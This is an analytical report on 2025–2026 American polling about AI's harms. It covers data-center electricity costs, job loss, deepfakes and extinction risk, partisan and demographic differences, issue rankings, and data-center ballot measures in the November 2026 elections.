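Support for the data center therefore fell 14 points with the first $5 and only another 11 with the next $45. Many people seem to object to paying any amount for a company's building. Plautz and Marshall are more optimistic and put the tipping point for most people between $10 and $25 a month. But they also report that a $10 increase halved support, and the remaining supporters were a minority from the start.

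The 12% who accept $50 a month said they would pay $600 a year, but the survey didn't commit them to paying it. Some may not have known what they were agreeing to, since roughly a quarter of the sample either didn't know what a data center is or gave a wrong answer about its main function.

### Human misuse or autonomous AI

These lists are little help in judging concern about extinction. The closest to a direct comparison is a question in the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked adults whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. 52% chose people using AI and 33% chose autonomous agents, while 2% volunteered that neither would happen and 12% had no opinion. Anthropic found the same order, with criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all ranking above AI "going rogue".

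Neither of Quinnipiac's answers is the same as extinction, so someone who fears extinction could reasonably choose either. A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus could in principle kill everyone, and an autonomous agent could do a great deal of harm that humanity would survive.

The gap also depends on the question offering only two answers. Suppose Quinnipiac had divided human misuse into scams, surveillance and terrorism, and the 52% had split into 20%, 17% and 15%. Autonomous AI would then have come first with the same 33%, and the headline would have been that Americans fear rogue AI most.

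### What people name without a list

An open-ended question avoids this problem. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Pew Research Center asked the 57% of adults who had rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to give their main reason in June 2025. The most common answer was that AI erodes human abilities and connections (27%), followed by its effect on the accuracy of information (18%) and concerns about human control of AI (17%).

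The full results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) divide concerns about control into "AI taking over" (9%) and "no control over AI" (8%). People who saw high risks mentioned job loss (9%) about as often as an AI takeover, a result very different from the ratings. Another 11% mentioned difficulty telling what is real, including deepfakes, and 2% mentioned the environment. Pew had no separate category for extinction, children's safety or electricity prices.

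"Taking over" could mean anything from killer robots to software that makes too many decisions. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a notable share of the answers mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which suggests quite a few people were thinking of machines that turn on humans. However, the example Pew published for the control category comes from a man who thinks society will be too slow to regulate AI, which is a complaint about government.

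Asking about "risks" may also bring dramatic dangers to mind. When Pew asked people who saw few benefits in AI for their main reason, 7% mentioned job loss and only 4% mentioned AI taking over. These respondents were different from those asked about risks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Three surveys from 2026 used other open-ended questions. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* reports what voters expected AI to change over the next five years. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words*, people described into a microphone how they felt about AI. YouGov had an AI interviewer ask panel members what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies.

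| Source and date | Who answered | Job loss | Loss of control or extinction | Energy or environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 1,515 adults who rated AI's risks as high | 9% | 9% "AI taking over", 8% "no control over AI" | 2% |
| Change Research, Feb. 2026 | Voters, from a sample of 1,741 | About 20%, including fears about concentrated wealth | Not among the reported themes | "Dozens" of people |
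| Slingshot Strategies, March–April 2026 | 1,087 adults | Among the three most common worries | Not among the three | Not among the three |
| YouGov, April 2026 | 1,184 panel members who opted in | 29% | 20% | 12% |

None of the four gives a separate figure for extinction. YouGov's 20% is for "long term existential risk", a theme that also covers weapons, changes in power and other large-scale harms. YouGov illustrates the theme with a quote from a man who thinks AI may have a bigger impact than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, which wouldn't necessarily involve any deaths. The interviews could include up to 12 questions, so people had more chances to mention a topic than in a survey with a single text box. The sample isn't representative, because people chose to chat with an AI about AI.

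Change Research asked about the next five years, which probably reduced the number of people who named extinction, since someone who expects AI to end humanity in 2050 would have no reason to mention it. Few respondents named energy in any of the four surveys, although it is the top concern when pollsters ask about data centers. Most people evidently don't think of their electricity bill when they hear "AI".

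The lowest figure for existential risk comes from AI users. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 of Anthropic's users in 159 countries in December 2025. According to a summary on the website aiscroll, 6.7% of them raised existential risk, about half the share that raised misinformation (13.6%) or malicious use (13.0%). Anthropic's users are hardly typical of the public, but the result makes it less likely that one in five people would bring up extinction unprompted.

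### The worried minority that a forced choice can hide

Asking people to pick one worry can hide strong concern about extinction. Suppose 30 people out of 100 rate their worry about job loss at 10 out of 10 and about extinction at 9, while the other 70 rate job loss at 2 and extinction at 1. All 100 would pick job loss, so extinction would get 0%, even though 30 people are very worried about it.

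In the same Quinnipiac poll, 38% of adults were very concerned about a threat to human survival and 33% chose autonomous AI over human misuse, so at least 5% must have been very concerned about survival without choosing autonomous AI. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because some people who chose autonomous AI were presumably only mildly worried about survival.

YouGov's interviews also suggest that some people feel strongly about existential risk. The roughly 240 people who raised it mentioned it nearly six times each on average, partly because the interviewer based its follow-up questions on what people had already said. There may also be a hidden minority who feel strongly about the environment, because YouGov found that the few who raised it were among the more engaged.

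Forced choices are still useful despite this objection. Someone who rates both job loss and extinction at 9 may still give all their attention to their job, and only a question that makes them choose can reveal that. But pollsters could keep much of the information that forced choices leave out by also asking people how strongly they feel about the harms they didn't pick. Quinnipiac already asked the same people both questions, so it could publish how many of the 52% who chose human misuse were also very concerned about human survival.

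## Who worries about what, and how it has changed

In October 2026, ABC News found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, as did majorities in every age and income group. Views on extinction differed more by party, with 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of it. The parties were furthest apart on economic inequality, where the shares were 66%, 57% and 36%.

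Comparing groups within one poll avoids differences in question wording, but the figures for small groups are less precise. In YouGov's (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens from March 31 to April 2, the margin of error was 3.8 points for the whole sample but about 7 points each for the 362 Democrats and the 309 Republicans.

### Where the parties differ

The table groups results by poll because the polls count different answers. YouGov's figures include everyone who was at least somewhat concerned, Annenberg's include everyone who expected a somewhat or very negative impact, and ABC's include only those who saw a high risk.

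| Poll | Harm | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Replacement of human jobs | 81% | 70% | 79% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | AI causing the end of the human race | 52% | 38% | 48% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Children's safety online | 66% | 56% | 57% |
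| Annenberg, Feb.–March 2026 | Household utility costs | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Employment and jobs | 66% | 57% | 50% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Environmental protection | 58% | 50% | 37% |
| ABC News, Oct. 2026 | People losing the ability to make their own decisions | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| ABC News, Oct. 2026 | Human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| ABC News, Oct. 2026 | Greater economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% |

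The parties differ most on inequality and the environment, which they disagreed about long before chatbots. YouGov found the same pattern in February and March when it asked about technology in general. Democrats were far more concerned than Republicans about its effect on the environment (75% to 39%) and on economic inequality (70% to 44%), while Republicans were more concerned about its effect on moral values (75% to 63%). Many people probably answer such questions based on the views they already hold about inequality or morals. For example, a Republican who doesn't see inequality as much of a problem has little reason to rate an increase in it as a high risk.

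Concern about deepfakes and children's safety is much less partisan. In YouGov's survey, Democrats and Republicans were also almost equally likely to be concerned about job replacement, but 59% of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 42% of Republicans.

Surveys differ on how much concern about extinction divides by party. In YouGov's spring survey, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was only 4 points, well within sampling error. Independents were less concerned than either, partly because 22% of them weren't sure, compared with 12% of Democrats. ABC found a 16-point gap, which is large given how few people chose "high risk". Democrats were 1.7 times as likely as Republicans to choose it, nearly the same ratio as for inequality (1.8).

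Even among only the very concerned, Democrats lead by just 3 points in YouGov's poll, 21% to 18%, so ABC's counting only the strongest answer doesn't explain why the two polls differ. Opinion may instead have split along party lines between spring and autumn. By September, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

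Party is still a poor guide to any one person's worries. In Clearer Thinking's survey, demographics explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned people were about AI. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. The data are from October 2025, and political differences may have grown since then.

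### Age, sex and parenthood

Younger adults expect more harm from AI than older ones do. In Annenberg's surveys, 69% of adults under 30 expected it to be bad for jobs, compared with 50% of those 65 and over. On the environment, the shares were 67% and 35%. The gap was almost as wide on household utility costs, at 53% and 25%, even though retired people on fixed incomes have at least as much reason to fear a higher bill. More of the older group were unsure about utility costs (35% to 24%), but that explains only a small part of the gap. Young adults may dislike AI in general and so expect harm from it in every area. In ABC's poll, 65% of people under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over.

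The age pattern on jobs reverses when the question is about concern. In YouGov's spring survey, 61% of people 65 and over were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs, compared with 41% of those under 30. The older group had only 132 respondents, but a 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Retired people can't lose a job to AI, so most of them must be thinking of others, perhaps their children and grandchildren. Older people may find large job losses less likely than young adults do and still be more troubled by them.

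People worry most about their own jobs in mid-career. In Annenberg's winter survey, 44% of adults aged 30 to 49 worried about losing their job or some of their hours. Among those who were working, nearly half did, compared with about a third of working adults under 30.

Age is also a rough stand-in for parenthood. Adults aged 30 to 49 are the most likely to have children at home, but 60% of them expected AI to harm children's safety online, compared with 66% of adults under 30 and 63% of those aged 50 to 64. Having a child at home is therefore probably not the main reason people worry about this, though it could still greatly affect how strongly they feel or what they do about it.

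Women were more likely than men to be very concerned about 11 of the 15 possible effects of AI that YouGov listed, including deepfakes (68% of women and 59% of men) and job replacement (48% and 42%). Men were more likely to be very concerned about political propaganda, surveillance states and a decline in human oversight. Most of these gaps are individually small enough to be due to chance, but Clearer Thinking also found that being a woman modestly predicted more concern.

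Concern about extinction again doesn't follow the pattern, and varied little by sex or age. YouGov found that 45% of men and 46% of women were concerned that AI would end the human race, and the age groups were all between 43% and 48%. The larger differences were in intensity. About a quarter of Black and Hispanic respondents were very concerned, compared with 14% of white respondents, although similar shares of all three groups were concerned overall.

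### People who use AI

In Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 54% of people who use AI daily at work worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI at all. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks hands-on experience reduces this fear, probably because users see where AI helps and where it falls short.

The survey can't show this, because it didn't follow anyone from before they started using AI. People who fear AI may avoid it, while those who use it daily may have jobs that it helps with and doesn't threaten. Suppose that using AI never changes anyone's mind, and that 40% of people who like technology fear job loss, compared with 80% of everyone else. If 65% of daily users like technology but only 25% of non-users do, then exactly 54% of daily users and 70% of non-users will fear job loss.

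Users also differ from non-users in politics and education, and these differences probably have opposite effects on how worried users appear. YouGov (2026) found in March 2026 that 28% of very conservative people used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal people. Because conservatives tend to be less worried about AI, this would make users look calmer even if using AI had no effect. Education probably makes users look more worried. College graduates are more likely to have used AI (73% to 60%), and Anthropic found that fear of job loss rises with education, so the gap between users and non-users might be wider among people with the same schooling.

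Other surveys don't clearly replicate Anthropic's result. In Annenberg's summer survey, 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected AI to be bad for jobs. Heavy users were less likely to expect a very negative impact (26%, compared with 41% of non-users), but among people who were working, worry about their own jobs hardly varied with AI use.

Concern about extinction showed the opposite pattern in April 2023, when YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users at that time were early adopters, and some may have tried the tools because they already thought AI was powerful. If using AI reduces worry, it evidently doesn't reduce every worry. A convincing test would give randomly chosen people access to AI, or at least interview the same people before and after they start using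 it.

### Which worries have grown

Most surveys on AI cover a single point in time, as Our World in Data notes, and few pollsters have repeated a question so that answers can be compared over time. The exceptions below are ordered by the size of the increase, but they cover periods of different lengths.

| Worry | Source | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers are mostly bad for home energy costs | Kennedy (Pew) | 38%, Jan. 2026 | 50%, July–Aug. 2026 |
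| AI's environmental impact (extremely or very concerned) | Labow (AP-NORC) | 41%, 2025 | 53%, July 2026 |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | Pew Research Center | 64%, 2024 | 71%, June 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over 10 years | Gallup | 73%, 2025 | 79%, 2026 |
| Deepfakes (very concerned) | YouGov, then YouGov | 58%, March 2025 | 63%, March–April 2026 |
| Losing one's own job, hours or pay (workers) | YouGov, then YouGov | 35%, July 2023 | 36%, March–April 2026 |
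| AI causing the end of the human race | YouGov, then YouGov | 46%, April 2023 | 45%, March–April 2026 |

Worries about energy and the environment have grown fastest. AP-NORC found that the share of Americans who think AI will do more to hurt than help the environment rose from 33% to 47% in a year. Opposition to data centers grew even faster. Between late winter and summer 2026, the share of Annenberg's respondents who opposed new ones in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country did not rise (42%, then 39%).

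Expectations of job loss have risen more slowly, partly because they were already so high. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a 7-point rise in two years, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a 6-point rise in one year. Gallup's figure had dipped from 75% to 73% in 2025, so the rise from before the dip is only about 4 points.

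In most of YouGov's surveys since July 2023, about 35% of workers have feared for their own jobs. The share who expect AI to reduce jobs in their industry has varied much more, from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025 and 41% in spring 2026. People seem to have become more certain that AI will take jobs, but no more afraid that it will take theirs.

Worry about deepfakes rose 5 points between March and June 2025 and then stayed at 63%. YouGov (2025) found that strong concern about people's dependence on technology, human creativity and face-to-face contact also rose 5 points each over the same three months. Such uniform increases suggest a change in the general mood, or a slightly gloomier sample, rather than anything particular to deepfakes. The table has no trend for children's safety because Annenberg has asked about it only once.

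### Extinction since 2023

The extinction question has the longest record of any in the table. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI …* (2023), a survey of 20,810 adults, found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned in April 2023. The share was 43% when YouGov repeated the question that November. By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, and it was 37% in March 2025. It then rose to 43% in June 2025 and 45% in spring 2026.

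Worry has risen 9 points since late 2024 but is no higher than in April 2023, so whether a graph shows a rise depends on where it starts. The first survey took place within weeks of a widely reported open letter in which technology leaders called for a pause in AI development, so worry may rise when such warnings are in the news and fade when they aren't. That would be consistent with people holding their answers so weakly that small changes in wording can shift them.

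The spring survey also helps explain why polls on extinction disagree. It found that 45% were concerned that AI would end the human race. A month earlier, when YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI, 41% were concerned, so that wording explains little of the gap with Quinnipiac's 73%. Even when the question named AI, only 18% were very concerned, about half of Quinnipiac's 38%. This strengthens the case that fewer than three in ten Americans were strongly worried about extinction from AI, at least in the spring.

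### Young adults and liberals

In Pew's longest-running question on AI, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was again 52% in June 2026. Although the overall share was the same in 2023 and 2026, it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Young adults' concern also rose on other questions. Gallup found that 75% of those under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 62% a year earlier, and 47% thought it did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. On jobs, they were mostly catching up with older adults. Labow reports that the share of young adults who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 38% to 60% in one year, overtaking older adults to become the highest of any age group.

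Only some worries have grown along partisan lines. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. Liberals and Democrats aren't quite the same people, so these figures can't show exactly when the party gap opened, but they support the idea that the wide party split ABC found in October was fairly new.

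President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", ABC reports. If supporters adopt their leaders' positions, as Lenz found, his words could have kept conservatives from becoming more worried as others did. But liberals may have become more worried for their own reasons, such as distrust of an industry whose leaders appear with Trump at the White House. YouGov's trends for the two groups are consistent with either explanation.

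The gap between the parties in concern about AI in general has also closed. In Pew's surveys from 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew (2025). By 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were. The national figure hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, so concern almost certainly rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans.

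Other changes appeared in both parties. In Annenberg's polling, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell most among Republicans, from 41% to 35%, although they remained the most trusting group.

### Outside the United States

Worry has been growing in Britain as well. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, during a week of warnings about the technology's risks. In UK interviews that YouGov conducted earlier that year with its AI interviewer, 32% of people raised misuse and online harms, and 26% raised ethics, fairness and social impact. Misuse was among the most emotionally charged topics, and one man over 55 said the manipulation of social media and news would "all end in chaos".

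These interviews don't show how the five harms rank in Britain. The misuse theme combines deepfakes with fraud, crime and dangers to young users, so its 32% can't be divided among them. The themes also differ too much from those in YouGov's American interviews to compare the two countries.

Anthropic's interviews with Claude users in 159 countries are a slightly better test. The Decoder reports that the top concerns were job loss and dependence on AI for thinking, as in Anthropic's American survey. But a few countries with many users could have determined that result, and Claude users aren't typical of their countries. To find out whether the American ranking holds elsewhere, pollsters would have to put the same list of harms to representative samples in each country. Electricity prices are the concern most likely to rank differently, since the effect of data centers on bills depends on the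 local grid and on how many data centers a country has.

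## Where AI ranks among national problems

Most Americans worry about AI, but few rank it among the country's top priorities. In September 2026, 16% told Navigator Research that AI was a policy priority for the president and Congress, up from 7% in December 2025, Boudreau reports. Many more named inflation and the cost of living (60%), jobs and the economy (44%) or health care (38%).

Other pollsters find much lower shares. The table compares Navigator's result with NBC's October poll, as Reason reported it, and with figures from Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) and Gallup (2026), for the July round of its monthly question about the country's most important problem.

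| Source and date | How people answered | Entry for AI | AI | Cost of living | Environment or climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau (Navigator), Sept. 2026 | Several priorities | Artificial intelligence | 16% | 60% | Not reported |
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | Biggest and second biggest issue, from a list of 16 | Artificial intelligence | 4% | 46% | 6% |
| Reason (NBC), Oct. 2026 | One issue | AI data centers | 3% | Largest group | Not reported |
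| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | One issue, in their own words | Tech/AI | 2% | 14% | 1% |
| Gallup, July 2026 | In their own words, sometimes with more than one answer | Advancement of computers/technology | Under 0.5% | 11% | 1% |

### Why the shares differ so much

The results vary partly because the polls differed in how many answers people could give. Navigator's top three priorities add up to 142%, so respondents must have been able to choose several, and AI could be someone's third or fourth choice. In Echelon's poll, 1% called AI the country's biggest issue and 3% the second biggest, while more people ranked the cost of living first (29%) than second (17%). Most people who name AI seem to put something else ahead of it. The Argument's survey gave a similar result, with 6% putting AI among their top two issues.

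Offering a list of issues also changes the answers. Pew asked adults which issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about, and gave a list to only half of them. The 1,793 without the list answered in their own words, while the 1,761 with it could choose one of five issues or name another. With the list, the economy rose from 27% to 47% and health care from 4% to 19%, so many people evidently care about health care but don't mention it unprompted.

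Pew's list of five issues did not include AI. Respondents could add it, but all the answers Pew left under "something else" totaled 3%. Listing AI might not have raised its share much, since Echelon offered it by name and only 1% made it their first choice. Among respondents who were not given a list, 27% weren't sure or gave no answer. Excluding them raises AI's share only from 2% to about 3%.

The name of the category also affects the result. NBC's 3% is for AI data centers, so it leaves out voters who care about AI because of jobs, chatbots or extinction. Exit polls in November, which asked whether data centers were a factor in people's votes, produced a far higher figure. Gallup has no heading for AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", where it put fewer than six of its 1,200 respondents in July. That heading reached 1% in only one month between January and July. Some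 answers about AI may have gone under "other", which took 4%.

Gallup's figures also fluctuate from month to month. In Gallup's running table, *Most Important Problem*, the share who named an economic problem was 28% in July, 38% in August and 31% in September. A one-month rise from 1% to 2% in the share naming AI would therefore mean very little.

### Low rank, fast growth

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in March 2026, though AI had risen more than any other issue over the past year. The firm tests political messages for their effect on support for Democrats. Its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a second set of slides published that month with the climate coalition America Is All In, ranked AI 30th of 40.

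The ranking comes from a maxdiff experiment. People see a few issues at a time and pick the most important (and usually the least important), and the pollster works out an overall order from many of these choices. People have to prioritize, but they don't have to compare 40 issues at once. The method can also rank issues that hardly anyone would name first.

AI ranked 29th, but Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that the same ranking placed it above guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion. A long list also tends to lower AI's rank because it divides the economy into separate issues. Gas prices had their own entry, and if wages, taxes and housing did too, a general worry about money could have filled several of the places above AI. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the issues are, so AI may be just behind the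 issue in 20th place or far behind it.

Navigator and Blue Rose agree that AI is climbing, although an issue near the bottom has more room to climb than one at the top. Opinion of AI also worsened between Navigator's two polls, from 49% favorable and 41% unfavorable in December to 42% favorable and 51% unfavorable in September. If Wlezien is right that people name a problem partly because it is going badly, some of AI's climb may come from people who like it less than they did but don't care more about it.

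### Job fears and power bills under other headings

Low figures for AI in polls on the most important problem facing the country understate how much its concrete harms matter to people, because someone worried about those harms may name a broader problem instead. A call-center worker who expects a chatbot to replace her within a year might say "jobs", and someone whose power bill has gone up since a data center opened nearby might say "the cost of living". Gallup would record both answers under economic problems, and nobody reading its table could tell that AI had anything to do with them. A parent who worries about chatbots might say "education", and someone who has lost money to a deepfake might say "crime".

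Blue Rose describes AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat" in voters' eyes. Reason makes a similar argument about the NBC poll. Voters' main objection to data centers is that they could raise electricity prices, and the largest group in the poll named the cost of living as the top issue. Reason concludes that anger about data centers is "clearly" adding to anger about prices.

Many people connect AI with economic problems when a pollster suggests the link. In Blue Rose's survey work on data centers, 53% agreed that more AI would increase their electric and energy bills, and 59% agreed when the statement also mentioned data centers. More people expected AI to hurt the cost of living than to help it, by 17 points. For the number of jobs in the country, the gap was 49 points.

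But this doesn't show that people are thinking of AI when they say "the cost of living", and they have plenty of reasons to say it that don't involve data centers, such as grocery prices. When Blue Rose asked people in December 2025 to check every statement that was true of their finances, only 51% checked that they could usually buy the groceries they needed without worrying too much about the cost.

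The open-ended polls give some idea of how much concern about AI could be hidden in answers about jobs. In July, only 1% of Gallup's respondents and 1% of Pew's named jobs. If all of them were thinking of AI, counting them would raise AI's share by just one point. Gallup's figure for jobs was 2% in January and 3% in March, so fear of AI doesn't seem to have pushed it up during the year.

Broader answers could include more concern about AI. In Gallup's July poll, 11% named the economy in general and another 11% the cost of living. If one in ten of those answers were about AI or data centers, that would add about 2 points to AI's share. The increase would be several times what Gallup found under its technology heading, but AI would still be well behind immigration, which 12% named.

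Much more concern about AI could be hidden when people choose from a list. In Navigator's poll, 44% chose jobs and the economy. If a quarter of them had AI in mind and hadn't also chosen it by name, the share with an AI-related priority would be 27% instead of 16%. However, Navigator let people choose several priorities, so someone like Marta could have picked both. In NBC's poll, she would have had to leave one out, and she would be unlikely to have chosen "AI data centers" to express a fear about chatbots.

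All of this assumes that a worry about AI's effects should count as a worry about AI, which is debatable. Marta's brother wants a lower electricity bill, and if the utility cut its rates, he might lose interest in the data center. His answer is good evidence that he cares about electricity prices, but weaker evidence that he cares about AI policy.

### How many people mean extinction

Fear of extinction from AI doesn't fit under any older issue a voter could name. In Gallup's categories it fits only under technology or "other", and on Echelon's list the natural choice is AI. But voters who care about job loss, deepfakes or copyright can choose AI too, so a poll that lists only "AI" can't show how many people mean extinction. It does set a rough upper limit. If 4% put AI among their top two issues, no more than about 4% chose it because of extinction. The poll sets no such limit for concrete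 harms, since people can also express those concerns through other answers.

In The Argument's survey, roughly a third of the voters who put AI in their top two also thought extinction likely, compared with 27% of all voters. People who give AI a high priority therefore don't seem much more likely than everyone else to expect extinction. Because of rounding, though, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. Some of these voters may have chosen AI because of their jobs, while others may think extinction unlikely but too terrible to ignore.

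It would help if pollsters asked everyone who names AI, "What is it about AI that makes you say that?" and sorted the replies into themes, including one for extinction. No pollster appears to have published such a result. Pew came close in 2025 when it asked people their main reason for seeing high risks in AI, but most of those who answered would probably not have named AI as a national priority.

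The follow-up would need a large sample or a question that lets people give several priorities. With Navigator's 16%, a poll of 1,000 people would put the follow-up to 160 of them, enough to distinguish a reason shared by half of that group from one shared by a tenth.

To find the hidden concern about jobs and bills, the pollster would also have to ask people who named the economy or the cost of living for their reasons, preferably without mentioning AI. Blue Rose Research found in March 2026 that 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but 52% were concerned when the question gave no cause. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since the question without a cause also covers jobs lost to AI. Mentioning AI evidently makes the same event more worrying. If asked whether AI was part of the reason they named the economy,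 many people might say yes without having thought of it before.

### The comparison with climate change

Climate change has long had a similar gap between concern and priority. In late February 2026, 34% of voters said it was very important to how they would vote for Congress, according to Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026). That is close to the 33% of adults who told ABC that AI carries a high risk of human extinction. But a week earlier, when Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked people to give the most important political issue in a few words, just 1% named climate. The economy also had a lower share on the open question, but its proportional drop was much smaller, from 80% to 29%.

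This gap has barely changed in 17 years. In July 2026, Gallup found 1% for the environment, pollution and climate change combined, the same as Yeager and colleagues found in 2009 with the traditional wording.

As with AI, the share of people who mention the environment or climate is higher when they can give several answers. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) reports that 12% did so in December 2025, when they could name up to five problems facing the country and the world. Including the world in the question may also have raised the share.

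Concern about extinction from AI could follow the same course and stay common for decades without becoming many people's first priority. It would also be harder to track, because nobody publishes a figure for it comparable to the one for the environment. Pollsters have a heading for the environment that they can follow from year to year, even if it mixes climate with pollution.

AI as a whole may be less likely to keep its current rank, because the parties haven't yet divided the issue between them. In July 2026, Pew Research Center found that 44% of adults agreed with the Democrats on environment and climate policy, 30% with the Republicans and 24% with neither. On AI, 22% agreed with the Democrats, 23% with the Republicans and 51% with neither. No more than 33% said neither in any of the other 11 policy areas. In Navigator's September poll, only 19% said that President Trump and Republicans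 in Congress were focused on AI, and 13% said the same of Democrats in Congress. If one party made AI a central part of its campaign, many voters would hear a clear partisan argument about it for the first time, and AI's rank could change much faster than climate change's has.

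## What the 2026 US elections showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, after a campaign in which candidates of both parties attacked data centers. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers played a crucial or major part in their vote for Congress. But in a TrueDot poll five days before the election, only 3% of registered voters named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15 issues. Lundry (2026) reports both figures in *Data Center Doldrums* and concludes that data centers were a real issue but not the main one.

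In NBC's poll, 56% of respondents called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, with 23% choosing "crucial" and 33% "major". This was the lowest share among five topics, below government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). Respondents could give these ratings to any number of topics. The five shares add up to 382%, so the average respondent rated nearly four of the five topics as crucial or major.

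Similarly, about a quarter of voters in the Associated Press's own Voter Poll called AI data centers crucial. The poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). About 4 in 10 named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, PBS News reports, which left roughly 3 in 10 for everything else.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes data centers as a major factor for over half of voters. CBS and NBC were probably reporting the same survey, since they shared an exit poll with ABC and CNN in 2024, and in 2026 both reported that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their own community. It is therefore safer to count their results as one piece of evidence.

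### What happens when voters can say "not at all"

TrueDot tested how much answers about influence depend on the question. It randomly split its 1,952 registered voters into two halves and asked both about candidates' positions on data centers.

1. TrueDot asked the first half how much those positions had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some".
2. It asked the second half a yes-or-no question: had those positions influenced their vote at all?
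3. Only people who said yes got the follow-up question about how much.
4. As a share of everyone in the second half, including those who had said no, 33% reported an influence.

The gap between the two halves was 24 points. With about 976 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 5 or 6 points. Asking "how much" assumes some influence, and a voter who dislikes data centers and remembers an ad about them can easily answer "some". The yes-or-no question makes it easy for the same voter to say that data centers made no difference.

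The lower figure may be too low, because voters whom the issue swayed only slightly might have answered "no". Both versions also depend on voters knowing why they voted as they did.

NBC asked about a "factor" rather than influence, so TrueDot's result can't simply be applied to it. If a yes-or-no question had reduced NBC's 56% in the same proportion, the share would have been about 32%. The shares for corruption and the cost of living would probably have fallen too, so AI and data centers might well still have ranked below them.

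OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey. The company needs data centers and benefits if politicians believe voters don't care much about them, so the survey's choice of questions deserves caution. The funding is a weaker reason to doubt the experiment, because both halves came from the same sample and differed only in what TrueDot asked them. The 3% also matches NBC's result from October. When TrueDot asked a less demanding question, what Washington should prioritize in 2027, 10% picked data centers, compared with 38% for the economy and 27% for grocery costs.

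### The local votes

In February 2026, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn them. In Ashville, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the village's deal with the company EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant.

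Lundry counts 47 local measures on data centers that day, in 10 states, including 21 in Ohio. Supporters of restrictions won 46 of them, with about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes and a median share of about 77%. All 13 measures that would have allowed a data center failed. Supporters of restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a proposal to require an independent review and a public hearing before the approval of large industrial projects.

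Other counts are lower. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports a tally by Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections. In that tally, voters passed 27 restrictions, defeated 13 proposals that would have helped data centers, and sided against restriction only in Harwood. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) also lists 41 measures and one exception.

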